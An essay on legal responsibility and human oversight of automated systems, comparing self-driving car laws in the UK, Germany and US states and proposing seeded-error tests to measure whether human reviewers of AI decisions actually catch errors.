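Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that the Act reserves certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles. The Act also prohibits marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself safely without monitoring. NHTSA could criticise the name "Autopilot" only as part of a wider defect, whereas British authorities will be able to treat a misleading name as an offence in itself. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would be an obvious candidate. *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* (Salisbury, 2026) links Tesla's decision to drop that name in Europe to its efforts to win approval in the EU and the UK.

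Progress has been slow, and as of June 2026 the self-driving test, the power to authorise cars and the user's immunity were still not in force. Some minor provisions took effect in January, including one that extends the offence of tampering with a vehicle to self-driving equipment and software.

The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. These were still a draft in September, when ITS UK, a transport-technology trade body, called them a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

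Driverless taxis and buses have a separate permit scheme, and taxi-like services need consent from local licensing authorities. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses the criteria London should use.

### Germany and two US states

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn away from the road while a Level 3 system is on. A Bundestag paper on the amendment describes it as giving legal certainty to consumers and carmakers. But whoever switches on the system is still legally the driver, according to the copy of the Act published by the legal publisher Haufe (*§§ 1*).

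German law also requires the driver to stay "ready to perceive". The driver must take over without delay when the system prompts them, or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using it no longer exist. Legislators gave road signs and bad weather as possible examples. The Law Commissions pointed out that someone who is not concentrating is unlikely to notice a road sign, or that the car has disobeyed it. Their criticism is persuasive, because a driver who may read email but must notice a sign still has part of the Level 2 driver's job and even less chance of doing it well.

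German law also leaves more of the existing liability with the vehicle's keeper and driver. According to the Bundestag's research service, the keeper of a Level 3 car is liable regardless of fault, and the driver is liable if at fault. The keeper's insurer normally pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

A second amendment, in 2021, allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved operating areas. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), was meant to bring such vehicles into regular use. The law requires a "technical supervisor", who can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or switch the system off remotely. The supervisor mainly responds to the vehicle's signals and does not have to watch the road continuously. The law suits a shuttle company much better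 than a family. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that it places most duties on keepers, and that a private person could hardly fulfil them.

Some US states have gone further, with far less detailed laws. Florida's 2019 law deems the automated driving system to be the operator when it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. This releases the person in the driving seat, but a system cannot pay a fine or appear in court. A 2017 Texas law instead made the system's owner the operator under traffic law. If a customer owns the car but only licenses the software, it is not obvious who counts as the system's owner. The British approach avoids both problems by requiring a company to be named before the car goes on the road.

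### One crash under three sets of rules

Suppose a car on a British motorway hits a stationary van and injures the van's driver while the person in the car is reading a message. In the first of three versions of this case, the car has a Level 2 system. In the other two, the government has authorised the car under the 2024 Act, with a ten-second transition period.

| Who asks | Level 2 car | Authorised car, before any transition demand | Authorised car, after an ignored demand |
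|---|---|---|---|
| Police | The driver answers and may face prosecution for careless or dangerous driving | The user is immune for the way the car drove | The user can be prosecuted, unless the car failed to deal safely with the missed handover |
| Victim | Claims against the driver, whose insurer pays if the driver was at fault | The car's insurer pays without proof of fault | The insurer probably still pays directly, and the user's fault would be easy to show if not |
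| Regulator | Can examine the model for defects, but no company answers for each manoeuvre | The self-driving entity answers for a possible traffic infraction | The entity must show that the demand was clear, gave enough time and led to a safe response |

In the third version, the user is still immune if the car hits the van eight seconds after the demand, even if they heard the alarm and ignored it, but they may face prosecution if it hits the van after 12 seconds. This deadline is strict, but fairer than the one a Level 2 driver faces, because an alarm has sounded and the car has had to keep driving safely in the meantime.

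A user who claims the immunity must prove that the feature was on and that the transition period had not ended. To use the exception for a car that failed to respond safely, the user need only present enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of that evidence will be in the car's records. UN Regulation 157 already requires cars to log when the system was on and when it issued a demand, and the Law Commissions wanted them to record location as well.

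The injured van driver benefits most from the direct insurance rule in an earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer pays first and can then claim against the manufacturer. The person in the self-driving car can normally claim too, whereas in most US states a driver found mostly at fault cannot.

The second version could end differently in Germany. If the car hit the van in heavy snow that the system was not designed for, a prosecutor could argue that the snow was an obvious circumstance and that the driver should have taken over without being asked.

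### The Level 3 cars that reached the market

Very few people have bought a car that lets them stop watching the road. Honda was the first to offer one, leasing 100 cars in Japan in 2021 with a feature for traffic jams. Mercedes and BMW followed with systems for ordinary customers. For Germany, the table draws on heise online's *Autonomous Driving* and BMWBLOG, and takes Mercedes' prices from *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) by 快科技, a Chinese technology site. The US details come from Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

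| System | Introduced | Top speed | Other limits | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | 2022 | 95 km/h from late 2024 | Motorways | €5,000 to €9,000 | Left out of the new S-Class in January 2026 |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, US | 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Some highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather | $2,500 a year | Paused in January 2026 |
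| BMW Personal Pilot L3, Germany | 2024 | 60 km/h | Divided motorways; no rain, roadworks or temperatures below 3°C | €5,110 to €6,000 | Left out of the new 7 Series in April 2026 |

BMW emphasised in its announcement, *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023), that the system also worked in the dark. But the system takes over only below 60 kilometres an hour, so it is mostly useful in traffic jams.

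Both companies replaced Level 3 with Level 2 systems that work in many more places. BMW's costs €1,450 in the iX3. Mercedes' new system handles city streets, traffic lights and turns, but the driver must watch throughout. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, announced a Level 3 feature in February 2025 but shelved it before it went on sale, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

Neither BMW nor Mercedes has given up on automation. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW was still developing the technology in November. Mercedes' plans are less clear. It had told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles an hour, but by November its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was talking about skipping Level 3 and putting Level 4 cars into production after 2030. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German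 trade magazine Autohaus, describes both companies as leaving Level 3 for now while robotaxis advance.

China is moving in the other direction, at least on a small scale. In December 2025, it approved two Level 3 models for trials on designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

### Whether liability keeps makers at Level 2

A common explanation for the retreat from Level 3 is that makers don't want to be liable. If a Level 2 car crashes, the maker can blame the driver, but in a Level 3 car the driver was allowed to look away. 快科技 argues that this shift in responsibility raises both legal risk and the cost of testing rare situations. *BMW Retreats from Level 3 Autonomy to Focus on Advanced Level 2* (2026), from the BMW enthusiast site BimmerFile, mentions liability as one of several factors, along with expensive hardware, differing national approvals and limited everyday use.

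The companies gave other reasons. BMW told investors and journalists that demand was too low to make a profit. A Mercedes spokesman said the company did not want to offer a system that had little benefit for customers. Companies have an obvious reason not to say that they fear lawsuits, so these statements aren't conclusive, but the prices and speed limits make them believable.

Rough arithmetic also suggests that ordinary compensation is a small part of the cost. Suppose a car drives itself for 2,000 kilometres a year over ten years, and liability insurance costs €300 for every 12,000 kilometres. Insuring those 20,000 kilometres would cost about €500, while BMW's Level 3 option was priced at least €3,660 above its Level 2 option. The estimate leaves out rare but enormous awards like the $243 million verdict in *Benavides*, which may worry a carmaker more than its average costs. But that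 verdict against Tesla concerned a Level 2 system, so staying at Level 2 does not remove the risk.

Mercedes' interest in Level 4 is further evidence against liability as the main explanation, because a company whose main aim was to keep a driver to blame would not be planning cars without one. The law does not explain the low speeds in Germany either, since Regulation 157 allows up to 130 kilometres an hour and both companies' systems stayed well below that.

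The claim is more convincing if it rests on equipment costs. Carscoops attributes BMW's decision to the cost of lidar (laser sensors), powerful computers and extra validation. Mercedes told WardsAuto that moving from its new Level 2 system to Level 3 would mainly require backup systems for steering, braking and power. A carmaker needs much of this equipment at Level 3 because it can no longer count on the driver. At Level 2, the driver provides the backup at no cost to the manufacturer. Makers may therefore stay at Level 2 less because they fear paying for crashes than because the law lets them rely on the driver instead of installing backup systems.

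If that is right, allowing Level 3 will not be enough to move makers away from driver supervision. Germany allowed it in 2017, and nine years later its two leading makers had gone back to asking drivers to watch. The consultancy TechInsights writes in *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) that BMW had managed the problem of handing control back to a driver but not solved it. The UK may fare better if its marketing rules reduce the appeal of Level 2, but it has no record yet.

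### A similar rule for AI systems

An AI statute could borrow the central idea of the self-driving test. A provider could count on a person to catch an error only if that person had the information, time and authority to do so. Otherwise, the provider would answer for the system's output as though nobody had reviewed it.

If recruiters see only a score from the hiring tool that mistakes parental leave for unemployment, they cannot catch the error, and under this rule the provider would answer for the rejections. The provider could change that by showing employment dates beside the score and flagging any application with a long gap. The flag would work like a transition demand, showing the recruiter which application needs attention. The software would hold that application until someone had looked at it, so an unanswered flag would delay the decision but not cause a rejection.

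If recruiters ignored the flags, responsibility would move away from the provider. Unlike in the British scheme, it should usually move to the employer rather than the individual. This is because a user-in-charge can put down a phone when the alarm sounds, but a recruiter given one afternoon to review 300 flagged files cannot extend the deadline.

The rule could also vary by circumstance, as the British test does. A credit tool might handle routine applications alone, with the provider answerable for them, and refer self-employed applicants to a loan officer who has their accounts. The officer would have a manageable number of cases and a reason to look closely at each one.

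Unlike these driving laws, Article 14 of the AI Act does not make providers answerable for a system's output when oversight was never realistic. It requires them only to enable oversight. The EDPS's advice to treat a system as if it operated alone comes close to such a rule, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

### Objections to shifting responsibility

Some products would certainly disappear under the rule, and providers would object that it discourages innovation. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 applications and wrongly rejects 200 people, at an average harm of €500 each. The provider would owe €100,000, or €10 per application. A tool that saves employers €15 per application would still be worth selling, while one that saves €6 would not. Losing the €6 tool would be no great loss, because it was profitable only while the rejected applicants bore the cost of its errors.

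The objection is stronger when nobody can estimate the harm beforehand, because a small company might abandon a useful product or be unable to insure it. The Law Commissions accepted some risk for a similar reason when they allowed cars to stop in a live lane. An AI law could cap a provider's liability or start with uses where errors are easy to measure.

A second worry is that human judgement would disappear from decisions that need it. A provider that pays for wrong outputs might restrict overrides to avoid disputes over who caused the harm when a caseworker makes a mistaken change. Employers might also stop paying for reviewers who no longer offered any legal protection. The rule would prohibit only reliance on a person who cannot do the job, but it would do nothing to preserve human involvement. Claimants would need a separate right to be heard by someone with the power to change the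 decision.

Causation is probably the hardest problem. In a road crash, it is clear that the van was hit, the car's log shows whether the system was on, and a court can ask what a careful driver would have done. But a wrongly rejected job applicant might not have been hired anyway. If 30 people are interviewed for one job, each has on average a one-in-thirty chance of getting it. If the job is worth €30,000 more than the applicant's next-best option, the lost chance is worth €1,000, which is too little to justify most lawsuits.

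If the law set a fixed payment for each wrongful rejection, applicants would not have to prove that they would have got the job, but they would still have to show that the rejection was wrong, and two careful recruiters may disagree about that. The British scheme can also rely on compulsory motor insurance, which ensures that someone can pay. Hiring software has no comparable insurance, and a provider would never pay for errors that nobody discovered.

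## Proposals to require proof that overseers catch errors

A rule that lets providers rely on human reviewers only where those reviewers can do the job needs a way to test whether they can. Some researchers want organisations to produce evidence of this before they use a system. Airports already collect similar evidence by inserting fake threats among real luggage images and counting how many the screeners catch. An office could test its reviewers in much the same way by inserting wrong recommendations among the real ones.

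### Green's case for reversing the burden of proof

The fullest proposal is in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for meaningful human input. None requires an agency to test how people would work with an algorithm before adopting it.

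Green argues that human-oversight policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a bad tool look acceptable. In Austria, an algorithm helped decide what support jobseekers got from the employment service. The service praised the algorithm's objectivity, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" that staff would review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed careless detective work, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

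Green would replace these policies with a two-stage process. An agency would first write a report justifying the use of an algorithm at all, given how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The report would also need evidence that the proposed oversight works. Green suggests quick experiments with lay people to find problems, followed by experiments with the officials who would do the job and a plan for monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has this power over surveillance technology.

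Without such evidence, Green would presume that oversight is "likely to be ineffective, unless proven otherwise". He bases this on research which, in his reading, mostly shows that people cannot reliably do the oversight jobs these policies give them. That reading is too sweeping, since the clinicians in Wang's knee experiment removed more than half of the AI's errors. But the presumption is reasonable even if the research is mixed. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between tasks, so an agency cannot assume that its own task is one where people and AI do well together.

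Even if tests show that overseers catch errors, an agency also needs to justify the algorithm itself. Green points out that better human review could make it harder to argue against a system that violates rights even when it is accurate.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by its purpose, which they say is to reduce risk, and derive four conditions an overseer must meet. The table gives an example of how each can fail. The Polish and Australian cases come from the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

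| Condition | Meaning | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change the system or its effects | Some Polish job-centre managers discouraged or prohibited advisers from overriding a system that sorted jobseekers |
| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it | A recruiter sees a score but not the CV |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose a course of action and follow it through | Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that the overseer's mind wanders |
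| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | Targets for staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme rewarded the number of welfare debt notices over their accuracy |

Sterz and colleagues argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. The conditions also help explain why oversight failed, but they are hard to use as a pass-or-fail test. Under this definition, an overseer needs only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the role, and the surest way to check for that is to see whether they catch errors.

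### Checklists, experiments and a framework

Langer and colleagues describe compliance tests that range from checklists to experiments, and both extremes have weaknesses. Checklists have no clear stopping point. An auditor could add items on overseers' skills, the length of their shifts and much else, and still not know how many errors the overseers catch.

Recent tools mostly help organisations ask better questions. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for hiring software, but left empirical evaluation to future work. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches legal duties to ways of checking compliance. Its methods for human oversight include checking that procedures exist on paper, keeping audit trails, and assessing whether operators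 can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An auditor could assess the operators by experiment, but could also just interview them.

Experiments provide more direct evidence, but a single experiment may not be enough. Comparing several ways of explaining an AI system's output, for example, could take several studies. Langer and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to rely on reviews that combine many results. A review could help a provider choose a promising design, but it would not show that the staff of a particular office can use that design.

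Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine so that together they outperform either alone. An overseer who catches most errors but rejects many correct outputs might meet the second goal but not the third.

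Their framework also distinguishes between people who review individual outputs, people who look for patterns across many cases, and people who enforce rules and contracts. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Filling it in for hiring showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The two people who must confirm a biometric match under Article 14 could do the same. The template can expose a bad arrangement before anyone runs an experiment, but Gaube and colleagues leave open how to measure whether oversight is effective.

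### The draft standards

European standards bodies are writing a standard on human oversight that could determine how much evidence providers need. In December 2025, AESIA listed oversight as one of several topics in a broader draft. Oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3, which DIN opened for public comment from August to October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

The draft's contents list includes "Testing for automation bias" and "Reaction timeframe", neither of which appears in Article 14. Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. No heading mentions hit rates, false-alarm rates or a pass mark. "Testing for automation bias" could mean an experiment with planted errors or a questionnaire about the bias, so the heading does not show that providers must measure how well overseers perform.

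The choice matters because, once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements (SIST, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). If the final standard accepted a questionnaire, a provider could gain that presumption without showing that anyone catches errors.

According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A good result in the provider's tests would therefore be weak evidence of how well reviewers catch errors at a customer that gives them a third of the time allowed in the tests.

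A separate international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, is less likely to require measurement. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes it as guidance for all types of organisation. Guidance can recommend a test, but an organisation can skip it without necessarily breaking a rule.

### How a seeded-error test would work

In the hypothetical benefits office, the program gets 20 of a caseworker's 400 files wrong each month. The office could measure how many of those errors the caseworker catches.

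1. Decide what counts as catching an error. Rejecting a wrong award is easier than working out the right one, so the office should score them separately.
2. Collect files with reliable answers, for instance from audits or from two specialists who reach the same result independently. Appeals alone would be a poor source, because claimants mostly appeal against errors they can see.
3. Plant errors that resemble the program's real ones. These should include the out-of-date income figure, which is hard to spot, as well as obvious slips.
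4. Set pass marks for missed errors and false alarms before anyone sees the results.
5. Mix the files into ordinary work without marking them, and keep the workload normal. The software must stop any decision on a planted file from reaching a real claimant.
6. Score each type of error separately and tell caseworkers afterwards what they missed.

Bauer treats a provider's promise to pay for failures as evidence that its overseers can catch errors. A seeded test measures that ability directly, at least for the kinds of error the office thought to plant.

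### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose a caseworker has a true hit rate of h and catches each planted error independently of the others. The chance of catching n errors in a row is hⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the hit rate is above 90%, the office needs a run so long that someone at 90% would achieve it no more than 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A caseworker who catches 90% of errors has a 5.2% chance of catching 28 in a row and a 4.7% chance of catching 29. To show a hit rate above 90% with 95% confidence, a caseworker must therefore catch 29 errors in a row. Showing a hit rate above 99% takes 299 in a row.

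If the office waited for the program to make these errors naturally, one caseworker would need about six weeks to encounter 29 of them and 15 months to encounter 299. Someone would also have to recheck every file to find the wrong ones, and planting errors avoids most of that work.

A test that allows no misses will fail many good overseers. Allowing a few misses is fairer but requires more planted errors for the same level of proof.

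| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed to show a hit rate above 90% | Chance of passing with a true hit rate of 95% | Chance of passing with a true hit rate of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 76 | 47% | 99% |

Even with 76 planted errors, a caseworker who catches 95% of errors fails the test more often than not. A failed test therefore means that the office has not proved a hit rate above 90%, though the true rate may still be higher than that.

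Detecting very poor oversight takes much less work. The caseworker in the earlier example caught only 10% of errors, though their records looked normal. Someone with that catch rate has less than a 1% chance of catching three or more of five planted errors, so an office that cannot run a long test could start with five.

The formula also assumes that the planted errors represent the real ones. Catching 29 copies of the same obvious mistake is little evidence that an overseer would catch a different one. A team's average can also hide a weak overseer. If nine caseworkers catch every error and a tenth catches 10%, the average is 91%, but people whose files go to the tenth have little protection.

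### False alarms and rare errors

A caseworker who rejects every recommendation will catch all 29 planted errors, so the test must also count false alarms. If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the caseworker catches 90% of those, review reduces the total number of errors only if the caseworker wrongly rejects less than about 4.7% of the correct recommendations. To show that with 95% confidence, the caseworker would have to review 62 correct recommendations without rejecting any.

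The office can count false alarms more easily by checking its records, where each one appears as an override. An independent reviewer could recheck the 20 recommendations that the caseworker overrode in a month and would find that 18 had been correct. The office needs planted errors mainly to measure misses, which leave no such record.

Another flaw in a test with 29 wrong files and 62 correct ones is that 32% of its files are wrong, compared with 5% in normal work. People are better at finding things they see often. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in 2013 by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

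Laboratory work by Wolfe's group suggests that people who rarely see a target mostly become less willing to report one, rather than worse at distinguishing it from other items. They miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. A short test with many errors can therefore overstate both how often overseers catch errors and how often they raise false alarms.

The office could reduce this distortion by planting errors slowly. Adding ten to a month's 400 files would raise the share of wrong files from 5% to about 7%, and the office would reach 29 planted errors in three months. This would take longer than a one-day exam but be much closer to the real job. Wolfe's group also found that brief bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. An office might therefore train people with an occasional intensive session and measure their performance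 with the slow test.

### Baggage screening and medical devices

Airport security has used planted errors for decades. In threat-image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. When screeners spot a threat, they press a button and then learn whether it was planted. The system records hits and misses during normal work, and the benefits office would need something similar.

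Hofer and Schwaninger examined these records in 2005 and concluded that judging an individual screener requires data gathered over time and a large, representative library of threats. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office found that the Transportation Security Administration's testing data was incomplete and that the agency was not fully using it.

Good scores on planted images also don't guarantee a secure checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, long after airports had adopted the software. Those tests covered body searches as well as X-rays, so they don't measure the same skill. But they show why outsiders should sometimes test the whole process with errors that the organisation's own staff did not design.

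Medical-device regulation offers a model of testing before sale. In 2016 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes how makers should test whether people can use a device safely. Under realistic conditions, representative users carry out critical tasks, which are those where a mistake could cause serious harm. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each user group, such as nurses and patients. The maker must investigate every serious mistake and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable.

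A test with 15 users is good at finding design faults but much weaker as proof that mistakes are rare. In a 2003 study, Faulkner found that groups of 15 users uncovered 97% of a system's known usability problems on average, and never less than 90%. But if all 15 people complete a task correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. A provider could use 15 caseworkers to discover that the income figure is hard to find, then fix the screen before paying for a larger test of the hit rate.

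### Cost and other objections

Small firms could reasonably object to the time and expense. At 12 minutes a file, 91 test files would take one caseworker about 18 hours, not counting preparation. Providers could do much of that preparation for their customers. If a provider spent €50,000 on a bank of test cases and divided the expense among 500 customers, each would pay €100. A firm that handles only a few decisions a month could have its reviewer take the provider's test, although that test would reflect the firm's own working conditions less closely.

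How much an organisation spends on proving that its reviewer catches errors should also depend on how much it relies on that reviewer. A company that says human review makes a risky tool safe has a weak argument for not checking that claim. If it expects the reviewer only to listen to complaints and explain decisions, the share of errors the reviewer catches matters less.

Fairness is harder to test because people may disagree about the right answer. But an employer can test whether a recruiter notices unequal treatment without knowing who deserved the job. It could plant pairs of applications that are identical except for a year of parental leave, give one of each pair a lower score, and see whether the recruiter objects. It could also give an overseer a month of results with a known gap between men and women, to test whether they notice patterns that no single file reveals. Someone would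 still have to decide in advance how large a gap should raise concern.

An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre shows that fairness oversight can be tested at a fairly large scale. The EDPS reports that 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending took part, some receiving recommendations from a fairer AI system and others from a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness. A test that measured only whether people could recognise bias would have missed this tendency, which concerns their intentions.

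Test results may also fail to transfer to other errors or conditions. The engineering students who practised on silent failures did not become better at catching wrong diagnoses, and a caseworker who spots income errors may miss errors about disability. A test result should therefore state which version of the system it covers, which errors the tester planted and how heavy the workload was. The organisation should test again if any of these changes substantially. A pass is limited evidence of how a reviewer will perform in new conditions, but there is even less evidence for a reviewer who has not been tested.

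Caseworkers and their managers could also game these tests. Tesla drivers learned the timing of attention warnings, and caseworkers could learn to recognise planted files. Managers could choose easy errors or let people retake the test until they passed. A caseworker who catches 90% of errors has a 4.7% chance of passing the 29-error test on a single attempt, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An independent tester could prevent much of this by choosing the errors, changing them regularly and reporting every attempt.

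Some gaming would remain, but it would probably do less damage than gaming a target for minutes spent per file. If the planted errors are realistic and hidden, the easiest way to score well is to look for errors.

### Testing before sale and during use

A test before sale can stop a bad design before it hurts anyone, while the provider can still change the screen cheaply. But the participants know they are in a study and have not spent months watching the system get things right. Tests during use reflect boredom, time pressure and the deployer's staffing, though by then missed errors may already have hurt people.

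Overseers' skills can also decline after a system is introduced. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. They cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies in Poland. After doctors began using AI in some examinations, the share of their unaided examinations in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something other than AI use may have contributed to the decline, but a test done before launch could not have detected it.

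Providers should therefore test the design before sale, and deployers should plant errors at a low rate for as long as they use the system. Ordinary logs cannot replace these tests. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that a log can show that an action happened without showing whether a person had the authority and time to stop it. A useful record would include who could intervene and how long they had. Janssen proposes an experiment to check whether richer records help experts reach correct findings, but has not reported results. Even a complete record would show only that someone could have intervened, so the deployer would still need planted errors to learn how often people intervene when they should.

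Someone also has to act when overseers fail. Green's rule makes this simple before adoption, because an agency cannot use an algorithm without adequate evidence. The FDA can also refuse to clear a device if the maker's evidence is inadequate. Once a system is in use, someone must decide to stop it, and managers may want to delay that decision.

The AI Act provides some of the necessary powers. A provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and market surveillance authorities can order corrective action. But the Act doesn't link these powers to a hit rate, so a provider could argue that a poor test result is not a breach. Regulators can also take a long time to act, as with NHTSA's unfinished inquiry into the Autopilot recall.

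A better arrangement would set the consequences before the test. The benefits office could require a second reviewer for any type of error that caseworkers miss more than 10% of the time, and stop using the program for those files if they miss more than half. Someone outside the team that runs the program should have the power to enforce this, and serious failures should be reported to the provider and the authority.

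The pattern of misses would help show who needs to fix the problem. If nearly everyone misses the same income error, the provider probably needs to change the screen. If misses rise sharply when caseworkers handle more files, the office needs more staff. If one person misses errors that colleagues catch, that person may need practice or a different job. Punishing people for a single bad result would be unfair and encourage them to look for the planted files.

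Sometimes none of these remedies will work, because the evidence a reviewer needs doesn't exist or the system acts too quickly. The organisation should then stop counting the reviewer as a safeguard and decide whether it would still use the system and take responsibility for its errors if nobody were checking it.
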